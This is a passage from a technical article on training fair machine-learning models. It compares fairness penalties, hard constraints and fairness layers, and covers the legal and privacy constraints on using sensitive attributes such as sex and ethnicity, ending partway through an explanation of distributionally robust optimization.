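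Suppose a developer plots the lowest achievable loss at each level of unfairness. Minimizing a weighted sum of loss and unfairness is like sliding a straight line toward this curve until it touches. The line can never touch a stretch that bends away from it, so no penalty weight produces the models on that stretch. To find out whether the curve bends away near the limit, the developer would have to solve the constrained problem first.

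The example assumes that the developer wants a single model. Choosing x at random, with probability 0.6 for x = π/2 and 0.4 for x = 0, gives an expected unfairness of 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.4, half that of the best single setting. Both settings minimize the penalized objective at c = 1, but the objective does not determine the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by using randomized models of this kind, so the problem matters most to developers who need one deterministic model.

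Adjustable multipliers don't automatically solve the example either. With the ordinary update rule, training oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues had to use a damped rule, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, and training then reached the right answer at every limit they tried.

### The case for limits

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use limits whenever a requirement is not negotiable. They object that a suitable penalty weight may not exist, and that one is hard to find when it does. A weight's effect is hard to predict, a value that suits one task may fail on another, and with several requirements the developer has to choose all the weights together.

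They illustrate the effort of tuning a penalty weight with a network that recognizes handwritten digits and may use at most 50% of its connections. Starting from one weight that was too low and one that was too high, they needed five more training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. According to earlier work by some of the same researchers, a constrained method can get that close in a single run. They add that overshooting the target hurts performance, but in their results training accuracy was 99.97% with 25% of the connections, the same as with 85%.

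Their most direct comparison uses a small artificial task, in which a linear classifier had to separate 400 points into two equal classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the 20 weights came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same values as step sizes, 15 of the 20 runs hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The closest penalty weight, 2.15, gave an accuracy of 74%.

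The sweep compares step sizes with penalty weights, which are harder to choose. A step size mostly affects how fast the multiplier reaches its final value, so many step sizes work, whereas a weight has to be that final value. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, and their multiplier settled at 1.83. The result therefore shows that multipliers are easier to tune, not that penalties cannot meet the target. The task also did not involve fairness between groups.

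Their remaining argument is that limits make teams more accountable. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. This argument is more about how teams work than about mathematics. A lender that publishes a limit of 0.05, tunes a weight until the measured gap is below it and reports the result is as accountable as one that trains with multipliers.

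Ramirez and colleagues also answer five objections:

- A penalty may describe the goal better, for example when there is no natural threshold. They agree, and recommend penalties for preferences.
- Penalties fit into standard training software. They reply that multipliers mostly do too, and measured extra running time of 5.2% on the artificial task and 1.6% on the digits.
- Penalties often work well enough. They accept this for trade-offs but not for requirements that a model must meet.
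- Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when small batches give noisy estimates of the violation. In their view this calls for better methods, because a penalized objective is just as noisy and non-convex.
- A model may meet the limit on the training data and break it on new people. They reply that penalties have the same problem.

The reply to the fourth objection is the weakest, because developers have to choose among existing methods, and Ramirez and colleagues themselves say that today's constrained methods often need tuning too.

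### A comparison on census data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, tested such methods on predicting from US census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. They limited the difference in average loss between groups, which changes smoothly with the model's settings, rather than approval rates.

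They implemented four algorithms. The switching subgradient method checks the limit on a small batch at each step. If the model violates the limit on that batch, the method takes a step to reduce the violation. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the loss. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimization problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while moving toward the limit. The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) combines multipliers with a quadratic penalty on violations, and SSL-ALM adds a term that keeps the model close to a running average of its earlier settings.

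None of these methods has a convergence guarantee for neural networks. Such a guarantee would have to cover loss and constraint functions that are neither convex nor smooth, inequality limits, and estimates from random batches. Kliachkin and colleagues found only three published algorithms that handle inequality limits estimated from batches. The convergence proof for SSL-ALM requires linear constraints, the one for Stochastic Ghost smooth functions, and the one for the switching method a weakened form of convexity.

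The first experiment used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white, and limited the difference in average loss between the groups to 0.005. It compared this method with ordinary training and with a penalty on the difference in accuracy. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. Kliachkin and colleagues report each group's average distance from the mean, which for two groups is half the gap, so the gaps shown here are double their figures.

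| | Error rate | Parity gap | Average of the true and false positive rate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.209 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Penalty | 0.211 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| ALM | 0.244 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromise, but the advantage over the penalty is small. The parity gaps of SSL-ALM and the penalty differ by less than the penalty's variation between runs, and the constrained models that reduced the gaps also made more mistakes.

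Kliachkin and colleagues also tuned the penalty's weight coarsely. They used a weight of 3 and tried no value between 2 and 3. On validation data, a weight of 2 gave a loss of 0.421 and exceeded the limit by 0.012, while a weight of 3 gave a loss of 0.539 and exceeded it by 0.004. ALM fell between the two, with a loss of 0.445 and a violation of 0.007, so a better-tuned penalty might have matched it.

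The second experiment is a cleaner comparison because the penalty and the limit apply to the same quantity. It used data from Virginia, divided into five groups by marital status, and a limit of 0.05. With a weight of 0.4, the penalized model had a validation loss of 0.512 and exceeded the limit by only 0.001. SSL-ALM had a loss between 0.530 and 0.542, with almost no violation. Kliachkin and colleagues say that penalized and constrained training performed comparably, although on test data the penalized model eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people.

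The methods differed in how much tuning they needed. Lowering the penalty weight from 0.4 to 0.3 made the model exceed the limit by 0.030, and raising it to 0.5 increased the loss to 0.550. SSL-ALM gave nearly the same result at all four settings the researchers tried. The experiment therefore supports Ramirez and colleagues' claim about tuning effort, but not their claim about the quality of the final model.

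### Building the limit into the network

Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly when its mathematical structure allows this. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, do so with a "fairness layer" at the end of a neural network. The network computes raw scores z for a batch of people, and the layer replaces them with the closest scores p that meet the limit:

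minimize ‖p − z‖² subject to |average p of women − average p of men| ≤ ε.

Suppose a batch contains ten women with an average score of 0.40 and ten men with an average of 0.70, and the limit on the gap is 0.10. The layer raises every woman's score by 0.10 and lowers every man's by 0.10. With five women and fifteen men, it would raise the women's scores by 0.15 and lower the men's by 0.05, because shifting the smaller group more changes the scores less overall. In this simple case, the layer adds a constant to each group's scores.

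A developer could make the same correction after ordinary training, which Troxell and colleagues call projection. The layer, however, also applies the correction during training. When the limit is active, the layer blocks the part of each training step that would only change the gap, so the network learns to make good predictions after the correction.

They compared the layer with projection and with penalties in four settings:

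- **Small-business loans.** The task was to predict default for 2,102 loans, with a limit of 0.01 on the difference in average scores between rural and other businesses and between new and established ones. Over 25 random splits of the data, the layer's AUC was 1.46% higher than that of projection on average. A heavy penalty made the model predict the same outcome for everyone.
- **Wages.** The data covered 1,200 employees, and the average prediction error had to be almost exactly zero for managers, women, older employees and seven other groups. The mean squared error was 0.0834 with the layer, 0.0838 with projection and 0.0933 with the only penalty weight that met all ten limits. Projection lowered the predictions of 319 employees, by up to 5%.
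- **Face images.** The tasks were to recognize smiles and to tell whether a person was over 30. With the most accurate of five networks, accuracy was 91.8% and 80.8% with the layer, 88.8% and 76.5% with projection, and 50.1% and 55.1% with a penalty.
- **Artificial data.** The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 datasets, depending on the batch sizes. It did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets where predictions also had to stay within a narrow range.

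The comparison with projection is more informative because both methods correct the outputs in the same way. It suggests that training with the correction in place is modestly but fairly consistently better than adding it later, though the two were almost equally accurate on wages. The layer also changes its network's raw scores, but there is no separately trained model to compare it with, so we can't count whose predictions went down. The wage limit uses each employee's actual wage, so that version of the layer can be used to analyze known wages but not to predict unknown ones.

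The results for penalties say less about penalties in general, because Troxell and colleagues tuned them to very tight limits. In the image tests, the groups' average logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) could differ by at most 0.001 for smiles and 0.0001 for age. Near a probability of one half, a logit difference of 0.001 is a difference of 0.00025 in probability. The penalty in these tests was also the square of the gap, which weakens as the gap shrinks. If the lender's loss is (g − 0.30)² and the penalty is ηg², the result is

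g = 0.30/(1 + η).

A weight of 5 brings the gap to 0.05, but reaching 0.0001 takes a weight of 2,999, and no weight brings it to zero. In a real network, a weight that large makes prediction error a very small part of what training minimizes, which fits the accuracies near 50% and 55%. When Troxell and colleagues made the limits ten times looser, the penalty's accuracy on smiles rose to 70.5% with one network and 64.5% with another but stayed near 50% with the rest. Its accuracy on age stayed at 55.1% with every network. They did not test limits as large as developers usually consider, such as 0.05.

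Tight limits do not explain every failure. On the artificial data, the limit was 0.05, and the tuned penalty still failed to meet it on 11 datasets when training and prediction both used large batches. In seven of them, the gap was about seven times the limit or more.

A disadvantage of the layer is that it requires each person's group at prediction time, whereas a model trained with a penalty can predict without it. The result for one person also depends on who else is in the batch. A woman with a raw score of 0.45 gets 0.55 in the first batch described above, but would stay at 0.45 in a batch where the two averages were already equal.

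Small batches make this worse, since the averages of a few people differ widely by chance. One network predicted age with 76.9% accuracy in batches of 256 and 57.6% in batches of 14. For a stream of small batches, Troxell and colleagues therefore offer a second procedure, which allows single batches to break the limit. It keeps a multiplier at prediction time and raises it after each violation. They prove that the average violation falls to the permitted level as the number of batches grows, but this does not guarantee that the decisions on any particular day will meet the limit.

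### What makes a limit "hard"

All these methods impose what the 2021 survey would call a hard constraint, but their guarantees differ, and some bound only a surrogate. In the Oklahoma experiment, the constrained models had a limit of 0.005 on the difference in average loss but still had parity gaps of 0.12 to 0.21. The fairness layer bounds average scores, so it would not change the "spread" case from the discussion of penalties, where half the men and none of the women are above the threshold.

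The fairness layer's bound also applies to each batch separately, so every batch can meet the limit while the applicants as a whole exceed it. Suppose one batch has eight women and two men, all with a score of 0.2, and another has two women and eight men, all with a score of 0.8. The gap is zero in both batches. Across all twenty people, the women average 0.32 and the men 0.68, a gap of 0.36. Meeting the limit in each batch guarantees meeting it overall only if every batch has the same proportion of women, which a developer can arrange in a test but usually not when applicants arrive on their own.

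Methods such as the reductions approach limit the gap between groups' actual decision rates, but they measure that gap on the training data. Suppose those data contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and about half of each group get loans. A model with a gap of 0.05 in the whole population would show a gap between about 0.01 and 0.09 in 95% of such samples. Training typically stops at a model that only just meets the limit, so the model's population gap will be above the limit about half the time, even if the model has not overfit the training data.

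Large networks can have much smaller fairness gaps on training data than on new data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognize blond hair in images of celebrities, using the grid-search version of the reductions approach to equalize error rates between men and women. With a tolerance of 0.01, the gaps in true and false positive rates added up to 0.07 on the training images and 0.20 on the test images. With a tolerance of 0.10, the test sum was 0.26. With a simpler model, logistic regression on the Adult data, the training and test sums were nearly equal.

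Rare combinations, such as blond men, cause much of the trouble because a network can memorize a few examples without learning anything that applies to new images. Deng and colleagues therefore changed the loss to require the score for the right answer to exceed the other scores by a wider margin for these combinations. In their formula, a class with one-sixteenth as many examples, after an adjustment for small subgroups, gets twice the margin, and the rarer sex within each class can get an additional margin. This reduced the summed gaps on test images to about 0.03 at all three tolerances they tried. However, they chose the settings by performance on the test images, which makes the results look better than they should, and their method had more settings to choose from than the ordinary loss. The improvement persisted when they repeated the training 20 times, but they used the same settings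 and test images.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem by splitting the data, using one part to train the model and a separate validation part to adjust the multipliers. If the model meets the limit only by memorizing its training examples, it violates the limit on the validation data and the multiplier rises. With four constraints, only a handful of multipliers adapt to the validation data, so they have much less room to overfit than the network's settings, which may number in the millions.

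Cotter and colleagues proved that the resulting bound on violations depends on the size of the validation set, not on the model's complexity. The bound on accuracy still depends on complexity, and the split leaves less data for training. The proofs require either a learner that always finds a nearly optimal model or strongly convex losses. In their experiments they used simpler versions without guarantees, and they report that these also met the limits more closely on new data.

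A bound of this kind does not tell the lender how likely the finished model is to break the limit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), made that probability part of the requirement. The user defines a quantity g that is positive when the model θ behaves unacceptably, for example the parity gap minus 0.05, and chooses a maximum probability δ. A training algorithm a, applied to random data D, must then satisfy

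P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls such algorithms Seldonian. They use standard statistical tools, such as Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality, to turn measurements on a sample into bounds on that probability. If there are too few data to support the claim, the algorithm must return no model.

This can take a lot of data. Suppose the lender's candidate model has a gap of 0.02 on people whose data was not used in training, and the lender wants 95% confidence that the true gap is at most 0.05 in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores or decisions, requires about 4,100 women and 4,100 men. A t-test needs about half as many if approval rates are near one half, but it assumes that the sample averages are roughly normally distributed. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the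 lender could not use Hoeffding's inequality to certify the limit even if the measured gap were zero.

Thomas and colleagues had enough data for their example, which predicted university grades from entrance exam scores. According to the project's UMass website, the records covered 43,303 students. A tutorial by Seldonian ML, which provides a toolkit for such algorithms, repeats the study for five definitions of fairness. It uses 50 trials for each amount of training data, while the original used 250. Repeated trials are necessary because δ limits how often training produces an unfair model, and a single run cannot measure that frequency.

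The probability also refers to new people from the same population, so the guarantee no longer applies if a lender expands to another region or the economy changes. The guarantee comes from the test on separate data, so a lender that trained with a penalty could get the same guarantee by measuring the gap on people not used in training. It would lose the guarantee if it kept adjusting the penalty's weight and retesting on the same people until a model passed, unless it corrected for the number of attempts.

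## Who holds the sensitive attribute, when, and under what law

All the penalties and limits described so far use data on who belongs to which group. The 2021 table lists the attribute as "known" in all these cases, but that label covers several situations. A lender may have recorded sex only for past applicants, or it may also ask every new applicant. A third party may hold the records, or two parties may each hold a share of the data that is unreadable without the other share.

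| Who has the attribute | Methods that can run | Methods that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The lender, for past applicants only | Most penalties, covariance constraints, the reductions approach, the proxy-Lagrangian | Separate thresholds for each group, the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues, the fairness layer |
| The lender, for past and new applicants | All of them | None |
| A third party that releases only totals | Measuring gaps, covariance constraints on linear models | The reductions approach, unless the third party does the training |
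| Two parties with one share each | Measuring gaps and, in principle, any training method | Methods that need too much computation to run on shares |

The training methods in the first row use the sensitive attribute to compute the objective, but not to make predictions. For example, a penalty may use the women's average score, while the model computes each woman's score from her other features. The lender could delete the column for sex after training, but it would then be unable to measure the gap among new applicants, which can grow if the applicant pool changes. The original prejudice remover does not fit this row because it also uses the attribute to make predictions.

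### The case for open thresholds

Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley argued in 2018 against using the attribute in training but not at decision time. They called methods of this kind disparate learning processes. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model that does not receive applicants' sex can approve women and men at different rates only if some of the features it does receive are related to sex.
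2. To close the gap, training must change how the model uses those features, weighting them for their link to sex and not only for their link to being qualified. This is different treatment by sex, carried out indirectly.
3. Unless the features reveal sex exactly, some of the changes affect the wrong people. Men who resemble women on these features gain, and women who resemble men lose.
4. The most accurate way to reach parity is to rank the people in each group by their probability of being qualified and give each group its own threshold.
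5. A decision maker who wants parity should therefore use separate thresholds openly.

The fourth step can be proved by a swap. Suppose an employer hires one woman and rejects another who is more likely to be qualified. Exchanging the two leaves the women's hiring rate unchanged and raises the expected number of qualified hires. The best selection therefore hires the people most likely to be qualified within each group, which means it applies a threshold to each group.

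Lipton and colleagues illustrated the argument with simulated hiring data. Work experience mattered for the job and hair length did not, but women had less experience and longer hair on average. A model that used experience alone hired more men. The group-blind model trained for parity nearly equalized hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It reversed the first model's decisions for some applicants, rejecting short-haired women and hiring long-haired men.

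An example with eight invented candidates shows the same effect. The first hiring rule requires at least seven years of experience from everyone. The group-blind rule requires eight years from short-haired candidates and five from long-haired ones. The last rule requires seven years from men and six from women.

| Candidate | Years | Hair | Experience only | Group-blind parity | Separate thresholds |
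|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 8 | Long | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Woman 2 | 7 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman 3 | 6 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Woman 4 | 5 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| Man 1 | 10 | Short | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Man 2 | 8 | Short | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Man 3 | 7 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Man 4 | 6 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |

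Both parity rules hire three women and three men. The group-blind rule rejects a woman with seven years of experience and hires one with five. Its six hires average 7.2 years, compared with 7.7 under separate thresholds. Any group-blind rule that looks only at experience and hair, never counts experience against anyone and hires three of each sex must choose these same six people, so none can do better.

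*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, uses student selection to illustrate how a group-blind model can affect incentives. The model reaches demographic parity by favoring sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who applied to work on machine learning would then have a worse chance because few women had done so, and the model could deepen the divide that its developers wanted to reduce.

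The argument has two limits. First, separate thresholds are impossible without the attribute at decision time, so a group-blind model may then be the best remaining way to narrow the gap. Second, in the fourth step, accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes. If past employers underrated women's work, the ranking within each group may also be wrong, and changing it would not necessarily make decisions worse.

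Separate thresholds also treat people with identical records differently. Woman 3 and Man 4 both have six years of experience and long hair, but only Woman 3 gets the job. The group-blind rule makes the same decision for both, but it passes over Woman 2. The choice between the rules depends largely on which of these results seems less fair.

The argument shows that group-blind training cannot beat separate thresholds on accuracy, but not how much accuracy it loses. Lipton and colleagues found practical disadvantages on several real datasets. In the comparison by Zafar and colleagues, group-blind covariance constraints roughly matched the prejudice remover, which suggests that the loss is small. This evidence is indirect, because the prejudice remover does not set the best threshold for each group.

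### What European law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits sex and age, so a European lender needs only an ordinary legal basis to record a borrower's sex, but it needs an exception to compare borrowers by ethnic origin. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and a job seeker or borrower may fear that refusing will count against them.

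The most important exception for bias correction changed in 2026. The earlier exception, in Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act, applied only to providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems. On July 27, 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers (organizations that use a system). A bank that buys its scoring model from another company can now rely on Article 4a to check the model for ethnic bias. The regulation classes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds for an exception under GDPR Article 9.

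The processing must be strictly necessary, a standard that the EU's data protection bodies had urged legislators to keep in January, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a also sets these conditions, all of which must hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- The organization limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents access.
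- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit methods that use the attribute only in training. A model with separate thresholds for ethnic groups would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it was in use, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to delete the data once the bias is corrected. Article 4a permits data processing but does not exempt anyone from discrimination law, so a lender that can lawfully record ethnicity may still be unable to base decisions on it.

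The permission in Article 4a already applies, but the duty it supports, to examine data for bias, applies to providers of high-risk systems only from December 2, 2027. These systems include those for hiring and for scoring people's credit. The date was August 2, 2026 before the Omnibus, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may use Article 4a but have no duty under it to look for bias.

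A second Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself, but it is still a proposal, so a lender cannot rely on it yet. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position (Netzpolitik, *Digitaler Omnibus*). A new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). Unlike Article 4a, it would not be limited to bias correction. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

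### Credit and hiring in the United States and Britain

US credit law restricts data collection more directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars creditors from asking applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. For mortgages, however, federal rules have long required lenders to ask home buyers for their ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor lending. Regulation B also lets creditors collect such data to test their own compliance. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the general ban as a case where a sensitive attribute is completely unavailable, which is too strong for mortgages.

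A mortgage lender may have the data for a fairness penalty but be unsure whether the law allows it to use them. Creditors generally may not take sensitive attributes such as sex into account in any part of a credit decision. A separate approval threshold for women clearly takes sex into account. A penalty that uses sex only during training is harder to classify, because the finished model gives the same answer to a woman and a man with the same record.

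If, as Lipton and colleagues argue, closing the gap through proxies amounts to treating people differently by sex, group-blind training may not be legally safer than openly setting a different threshold for each sex. But developers routinely use data to choose between models, and a lender could argue that choosing the one with the smaller gap treats no individual applicant differently. The answer may depend on how strongly the trained model relies on features like hair length, which have no link to repayment.

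Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited US employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose model counts as such a test could not use the last rule in the table of eight candidates, which uses separate thresholds, even though, of the rules that reach parity, it selects the most experienced people.

British law creates a similar risk. In *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) write that most mitigation methods need the sensitive attribute, and that many change people's outcomes based on it. They write that changing outcomes this way is unlawful positive discrimination under the UK Equality Act, except in special cases. They believe US rules may have similar effects, with more accepted exceptions. They note that organizations often fail to collect sensitive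 attributes because they misunderstand the law, so the attribute can be missing even where a lender could lawfully record it.

### Leaving the attribute with a third party

A lender can compare approval rates across groups without holding the sensitive attribute. Suppose an outside organization has a list of applicants' sexes, and the lender sends it the twenty decisions. The organization counts the approvals in each group and returns only the rates, 0.40 and 0.70. The lender can calculate the parity gap from these rates, and could train several models and choose one with an acceptable gap.

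Most training methods need more than these rates. The reductions approach, for instance, gives every mistake a weight that depends on the applicant's group. If the third party sent the lender these weights, it would reveal every applicant's sex. The third party would therefore have to run the training itself, and it would need the applicants' other data to do so.

The covariance constraint is an exception. In a linear model, the distance from the decision boundary is a weighted sum of the features, θ·x (plus a constant, which does not affect the covariance). The covariance is then

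(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) θ·xᵢ = θ·v, where v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)xᵢ.

The vector v contains one number for each feature. With equal numbers of women and men, each number is a quarter of the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature. If the men's average income is $8,000 higher, the entry for income is 2,000. The third party can calculate v once and send it to the lender, which can then train its model under any covariance limit without learning anyone's sex directly. But, as described earlier, a model with zero covariance can still have a large parity gap.

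A neural network has no such shortcut, so the third party would have to report, for each batch, how the fairness term responds to changes in the model, and training can take thousands of batches. Results from small batches can also expose individuals. If a batch contains only one woman, the women's average score is her score, and the lender can look up whose it is.

### Computing on shares that nobody can read

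With multi-party computation, several organizations compute a result together without showing each other their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure wage gaps by gender and race without seeing any participant's private data. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, describe a version for hiring with two parties, a company and a trusted third party:

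1. After the hiring process, a candidate gives her sensitive attribute, a, to a service that the third party runs.
2. The service draws a secret random number, r, and calculates two shares, a + r and a − r. The third party keeps the first share and the company gets the second.
3. To check for bias, the two parties run a joint computation on their shares. The average of a candidate's two shares is a, because r cancels, but the software never shows this value to either party.
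4. The parties learn only the result, such as the difference in hiring rates between two groups.

Suppose a is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the random numbers for a woman, a man and a second woman are 40, 15 and −22. The third party holds 41, 15 and −21, which add up to 35. The company holds −39, −15 and 23, which add up to −31. The two totals add up to 4, and half of that is 2, the number of women. The parties can count the women the company hired in the same way, by adding only the shares of the people hired, and then divide by the number of women to get the women's hiring rate.

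For this protection to work, the service must delete the attribute and the random number after creating the shares, because the third party has access to both until then. Creating the shares on the candidate's own device would remove this weakness. The random numbers must also vary widely. If they were always between −1 and 1, a share of 1.8 on the third party's list could belong only to a woman. Standard protocols avoid this by using arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so every share is equally likely whatever the attribute.

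Even an exact total can reveal one person's sensitive attribute. If the company learns that it had hired 40 women before the latest person joined and 41 afterwards, it knows that person's sex. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to the published results, but the noise makes small samples less reliable. He and colleagues cite a study in which fairness measures were reliable with 1,000 people at a moderate level of noise but required more than 5,000 at a much higher level. They favor multi-party computation because it adds no noise, although combining it with differential privacy would protect both the records and the results.

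He and colleagues use the protocol only for monitoring. In principle, the same technique can run any training method, since training consists of additions, multiplications and comparisons. But each operation is much slower on shares than on ordinary numbers, and multiplying two shared values usually requires the parties to exchange messages. Computing v for the covariance constraint would take little computation because it happens only once. Separate thresholds would defeat the purpose of keeping applicants' sex private. If the lender knows that an applicant scored 0.45 and that only women can be approved with a score below 0.50, an approval reveals that she is a woman.

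It is also unclear how such a scheme fits the condition in Article 4a that no other party may access the data. A share reveals nothing by itself, so a company could argue that nobody else has access. But in the version above, the third party receives the actual attribute first. If candidates created the shares themselves, both the legal argument and the privacy protection would be stronger.

### Whether people would share their data

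Such a monitoring scheme also needs people who are willing to take part. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries where the GDPR applies and analyzed 795 responses. They explained hiring software and multi-party computation with pictures, and participants had to answer three comprehension questions correctly before continuing. Each participant then made five choices between two monitoring schemes and could reject both. The schemes differed in seven features, including payment, the purpose of monitoring and who stored the data. Participants also ranked the features by importance and rated the options for each.

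Their choices did not match their rankings. When ranking directly, they put the privacy protection mechanism first, with 19.1% of total importance, and gave payment only 7.8%. In their choices, payment mattered most, at 23.6%, followed by who stored the data (20.3%), the fairness goal (19.2%) and the protection mechanism (15.1%).

Participants still favored splitting the data. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, they rated anonymization and encryption at 76, and at 86 when distributed storage was added. They preferred research centers (77) to commercial companies (57) for storing data, and regulators or auditors (74) to the developers of hiring software (64) for running the monitoring. They rated sharing data without payment at 40, compared with 80 for sharing it in return for a $5 gift card.

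The most relevant result for explicit fairness methods is that participants preferred their data to be used for both developing and evaluating hiring systems (rated 79) rather than for evaluation alone (72). They also preferred schemes that collected more data, rating demographic data with qualifications and hiring decisions at 75 and demographic data alone at 67. He and colleagues suggest that people saw these uses as contributing more to fairness. Non-white participants were more willing than white participants to accept basic privacy protection (80 against 74), although they may have more to lose if their data is misused.

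These survey answers show what people find acceptable, but they don't show what people would do after a real job application. The participants were paid members of an online panel, fewer than 1% of them aged 65 or older, and none gave data to an employer's monitoring scheme. The importance of payment is also a problem for consent because, as He and colleagues warn, money can pressure people who need it.

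Low participation can distort the results even if the computation is correct. Suppose everyone the lender approves agrees to share their sex, but only half of those it rejects do. The measured approval rates would be about 0.57 for women and 0.82 for men, and the parity gap would appear to be 0.25 instead of 0.30.

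## Training for the worst-off without group labels

A lender with no record of its applicants' sex cannot train for a smaller parity gap, but it can still try to help whichever group its model serves worst. Max-min fairness takes this as the goal. If U(h, s) is the average benefit that group s gets from model h, for example the model's accuracy for that group, the fairest model is

h* = arg max_h min_s U(h, s),

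the one whose worst-off group does best. In training, developers usually minimize the highest average loss of any group instead. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society maximizes the welfare of its worst-off group.

Max-min fairness allows inequality between groups. In the running example, women are the worst-off group by accuracy. Approving the three remaining unqualified women would close the parity gap, but it would also raise the women's error rate from 0.40 to 0.70, so a lender following max-min fairness would not approve them. The survey by Wang and colleagues blurs the difference between max-min fairness and equality by expressing Rawlsian fairness as minimizing the variance between groups' average benefits. A model that is equally bad for every group has zero variance, so it would meet this criterion.

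*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) points out that, with three or more groups, minimizing the gap between groups can conflict with minimizing the worst-off group's loss, even among models where no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's. Suppose one model gives three groups losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.25, 0.26 and 0.45. The second has a smaller gap between best and worst, but its worst-off group has a higher loss. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, consider max-min fairness particularly suitable for medicine, where lowering a model's performance to achieve parity is unacceptable.

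Max-min fairness is also possible without group labels, because a developer can require a low loss for every possible group above a certain size, including the real ones. This doesn't work for parity, because the people a model approves and the people it rejects are also possible groups, with approval rates of 1 and 0. Only a model that makes the same decision for everyone would pass.

### Distributionally robust optimization

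Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this idea into a training method. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the population. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) considers many reweighted versions of the population and minimizes the average loss in the worst of them. Each version gives every person a weight w, and the weights average 1. A version is allowed if the average of (w − 1)², its chi-square divergence from the real population, is at most

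r = (1/α_min − 1)²,

where α_min is the share of the population that the developer assumes the smallest group to have.

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on four people, and α_min is 0.25, so r is 9. One version gives the fourth person a weight of 4 and the others 0. Its divergence is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, which is less than r, so it is allowed, and the worst-case loss is at least 0.9. For any group with a share of at least α_min, giving weight only to its members also produces an allowed version, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. A developer can therefore keep the average loss small for every such group by making the worst-case loss small, without knowing who belongs to each group.

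A program does not have to search through all the versions. For any threshold η, the worst-case loss is at most

C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η, with C = √(2r + 1).

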